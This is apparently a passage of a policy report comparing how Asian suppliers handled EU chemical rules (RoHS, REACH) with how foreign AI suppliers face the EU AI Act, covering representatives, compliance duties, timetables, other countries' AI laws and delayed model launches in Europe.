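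Two suppliers of Firm G made opposite choices. Firms H and I were both foreign-owned and in the same industrial estate, employed 1,400 and 1,300 people, and made plastic parts for G and other multinationals. Each of their customers had its own purchasing standard. Firm H followed the strictest of them for all its customers, and even the parts it shipped directly to China met RoHS. According to the interviews, Firm H was cautious because parts it sent to G in 2008 turned out to contain bromine, a sign of restricted flame retardants, and G then required it to buy an X-ray tester for about 50,000 dollars. Firm I made different products for different customers. It isn't clear from the interviews why Firm I was willing to do this.

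In their summary, Michida and Nabeshima name Firm I as the only exception to the single strict standard. But according to their notes, Firm F, a contract manufacturer of circuit boards and televisions, also made different products for different markets. Firm D, a tea exporter, is a less clear case because it sold high and low grades to one multinational, which itself matched quality to local conditions.

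Eleven firms are too few to support a percentage, and five of the seven foreign-owned ones belonged to Firm G's supply chain. The eleven cases mainly help explain why firms chose one standard or two. Managers who used one standard talked about avoiding mistakes and keeping things simple, reasons that an outsider comparing only the prices of materials would miss.

### Inside and outside global supply chains

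About half of the Penang firms (51.5%) said they belonged to a global supply chain, including 46% of those with only local owners. The firms in these chains complied more often. Otsuki and colleagues combined the Malaysian and Vietnamese data and estimated how a firm's chance of meeting RoHS or REACH changed with its place in such a chain, its exports and its country. Exporters complied more, and so did members of global supply chains. Membership made a clear difference even for firms that did not export. A firm's position in the chain, whether near the start like a metal producer or near the end like an electronics maker, made no detectable difference.

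The likely explanation is that customers enforce the rules. When Michida and colleagues asked Penang firms why they had adapted, 47% named their customers, 27% their suppliers and 5% the government. The most common reason for complying was to avoid rejection (45%), and only two of 226 firms hoped to charge a higher price. Of the firms with EU customers, 72% had customers who specified which materials to use, compared with 48% of firms with Malaysian customers. According to interviews in Vietnam, the lead firm follows changes in the law, writes them into its own standard, sends the standard to its suppliers and trains them if necessary. Many suppliers therefore meet a foreign law without knowing it. In the Vietnamese survey, only 60% of firms could name the regulations they had to satisfy.

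Counting firms that did not answer as non-compliant weakens this result. A firm that supplies a multinational is more likely to have heard of RoHS and so more likely to answer the question. Some of the gap between firms inside and outside the chains may therefore be a difference in knowledge of RoHS. The interviews still support the finding, because the lead firms described checking their suppliers. Firm E audited its suppliers every year. Firm G audited its suppliers every six months, every year or every two years, depending on the supplier, and also tested the parts they delivered.

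Firms outside global supply chains mostly sold to less demanding buyers. Michida and colleagues cite a 2006 UNCTAD study of Malaysia's electronics industry, in which such firms sold mainly to less regulated markets, often at home. In Vietnam, Firm A sewed jackets and trousers for lesser-known brands and trading companies, mostly in the EU. It had no international certificates because they cost too much, and its customers did not ask for any. A small firm can therefore sometimes avoid the compliance burden by choosing less demanding customers while still selling to Europe. Firm A's customers also supplied or controlled all the fabric, so any duty concerning chemicals fell on them.

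The multinationals trained their existing suppliers to meet RoHS, although Michida and Nabeshima had expected to find that firms had replaced them. Many of these suppliers had followed Firm G to Vietnam from its operations elsewhere. Local firms supplied little more than boxes, labels and simple plastic parts, and the new testing and record-keeping made it harder for them to move up the supply chain. In Penang, about 18% of foreign-owned firms had had products rejected over chemicals, compared with 7% of local firms, probably because the foreign-owned firms' customers checked more.

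Duong, Otsuki and Michida (2019), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Impact of EMS Standards on the Firms' Attitude*, used the survey of Japanese manufacturers to test whether good environmental management leads to compliant products. They compared firms with and without an ISO 14001 certificate, and modelled certification and RoHS compliance together because a firm may do both out of concern for the environment. They found that the certificate may help firms comply with RoHS and REACH, but only where firms operate under strict regulation. ISO 14001 deals with how a factory manages its own pollution, and a firm can do that well and still sell a product that contains lead.

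### Did compliance open markets or narrow them?

A firm has more reason to sell a single version if compliance also wins it customers outside Europe. Two analyses of the survey data disagree on whether it does.

In a 2015 paper, Otsuki and colleagues found that firms that met RoHS or REACH were more likely to export at all and more likely to export to the EU, and that they sold to more countries. These firms did not sell more per country, so the paper presents compliance mainly as a way into new markets.

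Two years later, Honda and Otsuki, who had both worked on that paper, studied the same question for the same two countries in a chapter of *Regulations and International Trade* (Michida, Humphrey and Nabeshima, 2017). They again found that compliance made it easier to sell to the EU, but this time it was associated with fewer export markets and a concentration of sales on the EU. This suggests that firms make the compliant product for Europe and give up customers elsewhere.

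Both findings could hold for different firms. A firm that had never exported might enter its first market by complying, while a firm with customers in ten countries might drop some of them to concentrate on Europe. More likely, the data cannot settle the question, because it is hard to separate the effect of compliance from the effect of being a capable exporter. To separate them, the 2015 paper uses three instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm complies but are assumed to affect its exports in no other way: whether anyone had asked the firm to take measures on chemicals, whether it had an ISO 9001 or ISO 14001 certificate, and whether it had trouble finding materials. The certificates are a doubtful choice because ISO 9001, a quality certificate, may attract foreign buyers by itself. The 2015 paper cites earlier research in which meeting quality standards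 raised the number of a firm's export markets.

The size of the estimates is another reason to doubt them. In one version of the model, meeting RoHS raises a firm's chance of exporting by 53 percentage points. But when Michida and colleagues asked Penang firms how their exports had changed after they complied, 126 of the 186 exporters reported no effect, 58 an increase and two a decrease. In Vietnam, 71% of firms saw no change. Firms may misjudge causes, and a firm that would have lost a customer without complying would report no change if it kept that customer. Still, the safest conclusion from both surveys is that compliance mostly protected firms' existing sales.

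The effect of RoHS looks worse in trade statistics than in the firms' own accounts. *The Effect of EU Environmental Regulation on International Trade* (Honda, 2012) studies quarterly imports by 19 EU countries from 54 countries between 2000 and 2010. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Honda compared goods in the categories that RoHS covers, such as electrical machinery, with vehicles, ships and aircraft, before and after July 2006. For countries that traded with each other, the estimates imply that RoHS raised the value of trade within the EU by about 15% and cut imports from outside by about 29%. Honda's explanation is that firms inside the EU also pay to comply, but gain from selling under one rule in all member states.

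Honda found that imports from outside the EU were already about 35% lower during the transition period, from early 2003 to mid-2006, than before it, and about 44% lower once the ban applied. Honda reads the early drop as a sign that firms were already paying for new materials, but something else could equally have been reducing these imports. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004 and were attracting electronics factories, which would raise trade within the EU and reduce imports from outside even without RoHS. The product categories are also very broad, and one covers boilers and nuclear reactors as well as computers.

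Honda's results and the surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a firm can keep its European customers but sell them less, and the surveys could not reach firms that had closed. But if even half of Honda's estimate is due to RoHS, the 1.8% of Penang firms that changed markets greatly understates the directive's effect on exporters.

### Where the single-or-split rule holds

Under the single-firm rule, a firm saves money by selling one version everywhere when making the units sold outside Europe compliant (v × q) costs less than keeping a second version (F). The Asian evidence supports parts of this rule and suggests that other parts need correcting.

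F should include the expected cost of mistakes. Suppose a second recipe costs a plastics firm 30,000 dollars a year in storage and cleaning. If running two recipes also creates a 2% chance each year of a mix-up that loses a contract worth 2 million dollars, F rises from 30,000 to 70,000 dollars. The volume above which the firm should split production then more than doubles. Firms H and I could look identical from outside and still choose differently if one had already had such a mix-up or had more to lose from one.

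The rule also predicts that firms with larger sales outside Europe will split more often. The surveys barely test this, because nobody published the answers by sales volume. Foreign-owned firms in Penang are larger than local ones and did split slightly more often, but the gap would have vanished if two of the 54 foreign-owned firms had answered differently. In the analysis by Otsuki and colleagues, Vietnamese firms averaged about 500 employees, against 150 for Malaysian firms, and reported splitting more often, but clothing could explain that difference just as well.

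The differences between industries fit a little better. Plastics firms and electronics assemblers change materials from one order to the next, so a second version should cost them little, and about a third of them ran a separate line for Europe. Chemical producers in Penang, whose situation is closest to that of the firms under REACH, seldom did, but the sample includes only 12 of them, so this is weak evidence at best.

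The largest correction to the rule is that the customer sometimes makes the decision. Firms H, I and J used the plastic resin that Firm G specified, so for parts that go to G, the supplier has no choice and G makes the calculation. G kept to a single version, although the rule seems to predict that a firm selling huge volumes all over the world would split. The reason is probably that G's F is also huge. To sell two versions of a phone or a television, G would need every supplier of every part, in several countries, to keep two versions apart, and it would have to check that they did. F therefore grows with the number of suppliers as well as with the size of the factory. This may be why the single strict version was most common among multinationals with long supply chains, and why firms with many unconnected customers had more freedom to vary their products.

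A firm that makes one version of a product for everyone may still have to prepare separate paperwork for different customers. A third of the Penang firms had to report the chemicals in their products in several different formats.

The rule says nothing about what happens to an industry when all its firms adopt the stricter standard. Kaoru Nabeshima models this in the 2017 book by Michida and colleagues. Each firm in the model has a fixed yearly cost f if it sells only at home, and a higher one, (1 + θ)f, if it also holds the certificate that foreign buyers demand. The certificate does not change the cost of each unit, so it resembles a duty of paperwork more than it resembles RoHS. New firms enter until profits fall to zero, which happens when each firm earns just σ times its fixed cost, where σ measures how easily buyers switch between rival products. If customers at home spend S a year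 and foreign customers spend S*, and the two markets stay separate, the number of firms is

S / (σf) + S* / (σ(1 + θ)f).

If firms need the certificate at home as well, the number of firms falls to (S + S*) / (σ(1 + θ)f). Suppose the home market supports 30 firms without certificates, foreign customers spend twice as much as domestic ones, and the certificate raises fixed costs by half. Separate markets then support 70 firms, 30 at home and 40 exporters, while a single standard supports 60. The industry sells as much as before at the same prices, but through fewer, larger firms.

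In a country where home customers spend twice as much as foreign ones, the same certificate would reduce the number of firms from 80 to 60. The proportional loss is smaller where exports dominate, because most of the industry already pays for the certificate. In a small trading economy, the firms at risk from a single standard are those that never exported, like the 31% of Penang firms that sold only in Malaysia.

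## What does foreign AI law ask of a supplier with no office there?

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties directly on the foreign supplier because software can enter the EU without an importer. A personnel manager in Lyon, for example, can subscribe online to a program that runs on a server in Penang. A drum of solvent, by contrast, needs an importer, and REACH, the EU's chemicals law, makes that importer responsible for it. Under the AI Act, some foreign suppliers must also appoint a person or company in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

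### When the Act covers a firm abroad

The AI Act covers a foreign supplier that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or puts a system into service there, according to the current wording of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines placing on the market as supplying the product in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free app can count. Putting into service means supplying a system directly to its user for first use. The Act sets no minimum quantity, so one customer in Lyon is enough to bring the Penang firm under it. By comparison, an importer of chemicals can bring in just under a tonne a year without registering.

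The Act also covers a foreign provider or deployer if people use its system's output in the EU. Suppose a company in Ho Chi Minh City scores loan applications for a Dutch bank on its own machines and sends back only the scores. The company has supplied no software to anyone in Europe, but the Act applies because the bank uses the scores there. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which would protect a firm whose customer forwards a report to Europe without telling the firm. Article 2 does not contain the word "intended", so that protection depends on how courts read the two together.

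A firm that the Act covers only because its output is used in the EU may have a provider's duties but nobody there to answer questions about them. Article 22 requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative before it makes a high-risk system available on the EU market, and the Vietnamese firm arguably never makes its system available there.

Selling goods to Europe does not by itself bring a firm under the EU AI Act. A Penang factory that uses AI to inspect circuit boards before shipping them to Germany uses the AI's output in Penang, so the Act probably does not apply to it.

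### Duties by type of system

The Act bans a few uses of AI, and the bans apply to foreign suppliers too. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, from 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps. For uses that are not banned, a supplier's duties depend mainly on what it supplies.

| What the foreign firm supplies | Main duties | Representative in the EU? |
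|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Full set: documentation, assessment, registration, monitoring | Yes |
| General-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Yes, unless open-source |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, plus risk testing, incident reports and security | Yes, even if open-source |
| Chatbot, or generator of text, images or sound | Tell users, mark the output | No |
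| Anything else | Support staff's knowledge of AI | No |

The CV-sorting program from Penang is a high-risk system because the Act lists recruitment among the sensitive uses. Before selling it in the EU, the firm has to assess the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, make the system keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The firm must document all this and run a written quality management system that covers everything from design checks to incident handling. It then has to assess whether the program meets the requirements. Most providers of listed systems can do this themselves, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The firm signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, which can be digital, and enters itself and the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep the documents for ten years and the logs it controls for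 at least six months, and it must correct or withdraw the system if it does not comply.

As the deployer, the customer in Lyon must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, watch how it performs and tell its workers about it. The customer can do little of this without good instructions from the supplier in Penang, so it will probably write its needs into the contract.

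AI that serves as a safety component of a physical product, such as a medical device, is high-risk if EU law already requires an outside assessment of that product. If the AI is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer counts as the provider. This matters in economies that export hardware, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, eased these rules. Software that only adds convenience or checks quality no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody. The Omnibus also took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, so a Vietnamese maker of packing machines will find the rules in a law it already has to follow.

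Providers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained and tested the model, give the firms that build on it enough information to comply themselves, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The copyright duty may reach furthest. The EU lets rightholders opt out of having their works mined for data, and under the Act's preamble, which is not binding by itself, providers should respect these opt-outs wherever they do the training. Singapore's copyright law lets firms copy works for data analysis and gives rightholders no opt-out, so a lab there could train a model lawfully at home and still have trouble selling it in Europe.

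The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Few labs in small trading economies train on that scale, and far more adapt someone else's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a lab as a new provider only if its own training used more than about a third of the original model's training computation.

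A small firm that builds on a large model also gains rights against its supplier. If the supplier breaks these rules, the firm can complain under the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Transparency duties are the lightest and probably the ones most small exporters will face. A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, unless that is obvious. A system that generates text, images, audio or video has to mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Professional users must disclose deepfakes.

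### Research and open source

The Act does not cover systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for trials in real-world conditions. A university group in Hanoi can therefore build a diagnostic model, test it on stored scans and publish the results without any duty under the Act. If a spin-off company then offers the same model to clinics in Warsaw, the company has the same duties as any other provider.

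The Act's exclusion for open-source AI differs between systems and models. Open-source systems are outside the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have transparency duties. The Act still covers an open-source CV-sorter, which is high-risk, and the supplier of an open-source image generator must still ensure its pictures are marked.

Providers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to write the technical documentation, supply information to firms that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not be enough. If the model carries systemic risk,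 all of these exemptions end except the general one for research.

### The representative and the importer

Friedl (2025) describes the authorised representative as part of an established pattern. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, among others, already require foreign businesses to have a contact point in the EU. Under the AI Act, only providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models need a representative. A foreign chatbot provider does not need one unless its product also falls into one of those groups.

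The provider appoints the representative by written mandate before its product goes on the EU market. For a high-risk system, the representative checks that the declaration and technical documentation exist and that the provider has carried out the right assessment. It keeps copies for ten years, gives the authorities what they ask for and, where applicable, registers the system. For a general-purpose model, the representative deals mainly with the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the Act. The authorities may write to the representative instead of the provider.

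The representative must also end the mandate and tell the authorities why if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. A provider in Penang that loses its representative this way cannot show importers that it has one until it finds another willing to take it on.

If a company in the EU brings a foreign firm's high-risk system to market under the foreign firm's name, that company is an importer and must verify that the provider has done the assessment, written the documentation, applied the CE mark and appointed a representative. The importer must also put its own name and address on the system or the papers and keep key documents for ten years. It must not sell the system if it has good reason to think the system does not comply.

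If the European company sells the product under its own name, it replaces the Penang firm as the provider of that system. The Penang firm must still hand over documentation and give technical access for testing, and since the Omnibus the authorities can fine it for failing to cooperate. This arrangement is the closest the AI Act comes to letting a supplier do what a chemical producer does when it leaves registration to its importer. The drawback for the Penang firm is that the customers in Lyon will never see its name.

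### Two kinds of representative

The authorised representative resembles REACH's only representative in name and in little else.

| | REACH: only representative | AI Act: authorised representative |
|---|---|---|
| Must the foreign firm appoint one? | No, importers can register instead | Yes, for high-risk systems and most general-purpose models |
| Who holds the file? | The representative, in its own name | The provider; the representative keeps a copy |
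| Who answers for breaches? | The representative | The provider, and the representative for its own tasks |
| Is the importer relieved? | Yes, it no longer has to register | No, it makes its own checks |
| Do competitors share data? | Yes, they file jointly | No |

A small exporter clearly benefits from holding its own file. A chemical producer needs its old representative's consent to move a registration, but an AI provider that falls out with its representative can give a new one a mandate and a copy of the documents, since nothing in Article 22 requires the old one to agree. Had Article 22 applied at the time of Brexit, an AI provider with a representative in London would have needed only a new mandate and an updated database entry, not a transfer of registrations.

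In exchange, the exporter carries the liability. European authorities cannot penalise a foreign chemical producer under REACH, but under the AI Act they can fine a foreign provider up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties on high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of 2 million euros risks at most 60,000 euros. Collecting the money from a firm with no European assets would be difficult. The Omnibus gave the AI Office power to inspect the premises of some AI companies, but only premises in the EU. An order to take the product off the market, or an importer's reluctance to handle it, is a more credible threat than a fine.

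A representative responsible only for its own tasks should charge less than one that takes over all of an importer's obligations. But its responsibility may grow, because the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software, lets injured people claim against the authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Representatives will probably want insurance or indemnities, and a small provider without a track record will find both harder to offer.

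REACH is easier on importers than the AI Act. A chemical producer with a representative can tell a new customer that registration is taken care of, which helps it sell. A software exporter can only tell its importer that the papers are ready to inspect, and an importer that risks a fine may prefer a well-known supplier. But the AI Act fixes one weakness of REACH, whose inspectors found importers that named the wrong representative or one that did not exist. An AI importer has to verify the appointment before it sells anything.

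The biggest difference is in data. Companies that register the same chemical share the cost of the studies, but no two CV-sorting programs are the same, so each provider has to test and document its own. The Penang firm therefore bears the whole cost, like a chemical producer whose substance nobody else has registered. But it does not depend on a rival as lead registrant, and it has no reason to show competitors how its product works.

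The closest thing to shared compliance work is a harmonised standard, a technical specification that providers can follow to be presumed compliant. Small companies would rather follow a published method than write and defend their own, as a large company can. The standards for high-risk AI are late, which the Omnibus gives as one reason for postponing the rules.

REACH requires more data from producers in higher tonnage bands, but the AI Act has no equivalent bands for sales. One assessment covers the CV-sorter whether the firm has one European customer or five hundred, so nearly all the compliance work comes with the first sale. A chemical producer can test the European market with a few hundred kilograms, but an AI firm with a high-risk product has no similar way to start small.

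### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Omnibus changed the date of the largest stage when it took effect on 27 July 2026, only days before that stage was due.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models, including the representative |
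| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" and child-abuse systems; marking duty for generators sold before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products |
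| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The start date for the duty to appoint a representative for high-risk systems has changed along with the other rules for these systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22* shows. Some articles from mid-2026 and an older European Commission page still give the old dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The duty to appoint a representative for general-purpose models still dates from 2 August 2025, according to GDPRLocal's *Article 54*, so a foreign lab selling a new closed model in Europe without a representative is already in breach.

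Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, one unit on the market by then is enough to qualify. If the Penang firm lawfully sells its CV-sorter to a single European customer before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others after that date. The exemption most helps makers of equipment that stays the same for years. Software firms update their products constantly, and sooner or later an update will be a significant change.

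Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. This is roughly right for large suppliers, since most of the requirements for high-risk systems remain. Small firms got a little more relief. Firms with fewer than 250 employees, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and small firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management. Neither concession is limited to firms based in the EU. But the Act gives priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under official supervision, only to small firms with an office or branch in the EU.

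### South Korea, California and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It too requires a domestic representative, but only from larger foreign firms. A firm with no Korean address needs one if it has annual revenue of at least a trillion won (about 700 million dollars), AI service sales of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out its duties, the Act holds the foreign firm responsible, whereas REACH holds the representative responsible.

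The Penang firm would almost certainly fall below those thresholds. It would still have to manage risks and explain its system, because Korea treats hiring as a "high-impact" use. Any supplier of generative AI also has to tell users about it. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and does not require a local representative. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They must publish a report on each new model and normally tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a safety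 framework. Nearly all firms in small trading economies fall outside the law, but many buy their models from companies it covers.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from abroad. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the authorities. If a foreign service does not comply, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked. The measures exclude research and internal company use, so they probably would not apply to a tool that a Chinese employer used only internally. A foreign consumer chatbot would be covered, and because the measures have no provision for appointing a representative, its maker would in practice probably need a Chinese company to run the service and file the algorithm.

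## Will AI suppliers sell one version everywhere or a separate one for Europe?

Like a chemical factory, a software firm does better with a single version when v × q is less than F. But an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so v is mostly the loss to users outside Europe from the effects of European rules, such as missing features, slower processes or less accurate answers. F is the cost of building, testing and updating a second version and making sure that Europeans get the right one.

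Suppose the firm in Penang that makes CV-sorting software has 300 customers outside Europe, each paying 2,000 euros a year (the numbers are invented). To comply with the AI Act, it adds a step in which a recruiter must confirm every rejection. Customers outside Europe find this tedious and would pay 100 euros a year less for the program, so selling one version everywhere would cost the firm 30,000 euros a year. If a programmer can switch the step off outside Europe for 5,000 euros a year, the firm will sell a separate version for Europe.

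Now suppose the firm complies by retraining the program on more balanced data. This also makes it worth 100 euros less to customers elsewhere, because it no longer reproduces their past choices as closely. Offering a second version would now require a second model, with its own training, tests and updates. If that costs 80,000 euros a year, the firm will sell the retrained program everywhere.

Compliance can also add wages to v. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021, a number that grows almost in proportion to its users. If human oversight of an AI system needs staff in the same way, extending it to customers outside Europe raises the wage bill with each customer, so the firm has a reason to limit it to Europeans.

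### Early and late forks

Siegmann and Anderljung call the point where two versions diverge a fork. The fork is early if the versions differ in their training data and late if they differ only in what users see. Tesla made a late fork after European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, using a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do only in Europe. An early fork costs far more, because a developer that trains two models pays the largest fixed cost twice. Distinguishing Europeans from other users adds little to the fixed cost of a separate version. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that checking internet addresses or selling the European version through European app stores will be enough.

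The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models mostly concern training, so a lab cannot easily comply with them for Europe alone. If a lab respects a French newspaper's opt-out, it leaves the newspaper out of the training data, and users in Jakarta also get a model that has not learned from it. To sell a model in Asia that has, the lab would have to train again. Users probably lose little if one newspaper opts out, but they could lose a lot if most publishers do, and then the lab might prefer to keep the model out of Europe.

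The lab also has to publish a summary of its training data, which an author in California can read too, perhaps before suing. Risk tests on the largest models also matter outside Europe, because a lab that finds a fault while preparing for European sales knows that every copy has it. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if the lab put a filter on the European version only, an American court might ask why it left a known fault in the American version. They also raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that firms might deliberately separate their products and risk teams so that a fault found in Europe is not evidence about what they sell elsewhere.

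Documentation is easier to confine to Europe, since the Penang firm can write a technical file and show it only to its European customers. But it has little reason to withhold the file from others, because copying it is free and some customers elsewhere may want it. On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, a model's documentation is on a public page, so anyone can read what a developer adds for Europe. A firm's internal procedures will probably spread too. A study for the European Commission put the cost of a new quality management system at 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus 71,400 a year to maintain it. A firm that has paid this much is unlikely to set up a second, looser system for customers in Indonesia.

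Developers can easily show AI labels only to visitors from Europe, since a notice that a chatbot is a machine takes one line of text. Siegmann and Anderljung expect such notices to spread beyond Europe only if people elsewhere come to see a missing notice as dishonest.

Marking generated images so that software can recognise them is harder to confine to Europe. The supplier knows where its user is but not where the picture will go, and the Act can apply when people in the EU use the output. An unmarked picture from a Vietnamese advertising tool may appear on a Belgian website the same day. This risk is part of F, as is the risk of mixing up two recipes in a plastics factory.

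EU bans usually have no effect elsewhere. Because the EU bans emotion recognition in offices, a supplier of such a tool has to withdraw it from the EU or remove the function there, but customers elsewhere are unaffected. Siegmann and Anderljung see two exceptions. A firm may adjust a product to avoid a ban and then find it simpler to keep the adjustment everywhere, and a ban may change opinion abroad. Opinion can also influence what suppliers sell without a ban, as in 2020, when Microsoft, Amazon and IBM announced they would stop offering facial recognition to American police departments.

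### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted a partial effect while the AI Act was still a proposal and before ChatGPT existed. The EU accounted for between 5 and 20% of world spending on AI, so large suppliers would probably stay in the market, and a few multinationals dominated the industry. But the proposal's strict rules covered only an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market, and many of the high-risk uses it listed were in government or in firms that operate in one country.

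| Use of AI | Spread beyond the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Likely | Makers sell one design worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| Hiring and managing workers | Likely on international platforms, uncertain elsewhere | A platform runs one system for all countries, but the signs of a good employee vary by region |
| General-purpose models | Plausible | Customers who build high-risk products on them need help to comply |
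| Legal work, biometric categorisation | Possible | Buyers want proof that the product is trustworthy |
| Credit scoring, utilities | Unlikely | Most suppliers are national and follow national rules |
| Police, courts, border control | Unlikely | Governments buy for one country |

They thought that several duties on high-risk systems had a good chance of spreading: risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They expected the same of the data rules, with one large reservation. The Act requires training data to suit the place where customers will use the system. If regulators took this to mean European data, developers would need a separate European model anyway, and could then cheaply add new European rules to that model alone. The CV-sorter may be in this position. If the Penang firm tunes its program to each country's labour market, it has already paid most of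 F.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected much of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals, to affect services only in Europe, because companies could separate their European services at low cost. This part of their forecast has been the most accurate so far. Most of the rest is still untested, since the rules for AI in hiring, credit and similar uses do not start until December 2027.

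### Reasons to expect less

In a 2024 article, Almada and Anca Radu agreed that the Act would probably have a limited effect abroad through high-risk systems and the largest models. They stressed that most developers build on models from a few big companies, and a small firm cannot make a separate European version of a model it rents. They were less sure that compliance with the Act would satisfy other governments. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act largely as a product safety law. A country with wider powers could regulate those rights directly and require more. They also feared that firms would treat a safety certificate as enough and neglect harms that product tests don't measure, such as damage to democracy.

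A year later Almada was more sceptical. Many countries lack the experts to run a law like the AI Act, and some of their legislators may deliberately avoid the EU's model. Companies might also lobby against it. In Vogel's account, exporters favour a strict law at home because it burdens their local rivals more than it burdens them. A software exporter that can meet the standard by changing a setting gains much less from such a law, and has a reason to oppose it if it finds the rules cumbersome.

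Alex Engler, whose work Siegmann and Anderljung discuss, also predicted a limited effect, mainly on international platforms such as LinkedIn, where the same algorithms recommend jobs and candidates across borders. A supplier can also sell its ordinary product elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later, a possibility that Siegmann and Anderljung mention but that received less attention.

### Late, reduced or withheld

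AI suppliers have sometimes released models later in Europe than in the United States, or not released them there at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language models and model versions that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest share, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

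Europeans got about nine in ten releases at the same time as Americans. Suppliers seem to sell one version in both places, but the timing isn't evidence of a Brussels effect, because a model can reach Europe on time even if no European rule changed it.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and refusals to regulation. The total appears to count EU and UK cases separately. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main legal obstacle, especially the question of whether a company may train on personal data, and it affected images, audio and live video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

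The researchers relied on public sources to find the causes of launch delays, and the companies wrote many of those sources. A company that is late with a translation or short of chips may prefer to blame EU regulation. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe the companies are slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent.

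The table lists the best-known cases. Some concern features built into phones or search engines, which GovAI's count of models leaves out.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy's regulator restricted it for a month | GDPR |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Meta withheld them and offered a text-only model | GDPR |
| OpenAI's advanced voice mode, 2024 | About a month late | AI Act |
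| Google's AI Overviews, 2024 | Nine months late, at first in eight member states | GDPR, DMA and AI Act |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Arrived on iPhones in spring 2025 | DMA |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Meta's licence excluded EU firms | Not stated |
| Siri AI, 2026 | Apple withheld it on iPhones and iPads only | DMA |

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports the delays to Google's and Apple's products, and that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, linked Apple to the DMA, OpenAI to the AI Act and Meta to the GDPR.

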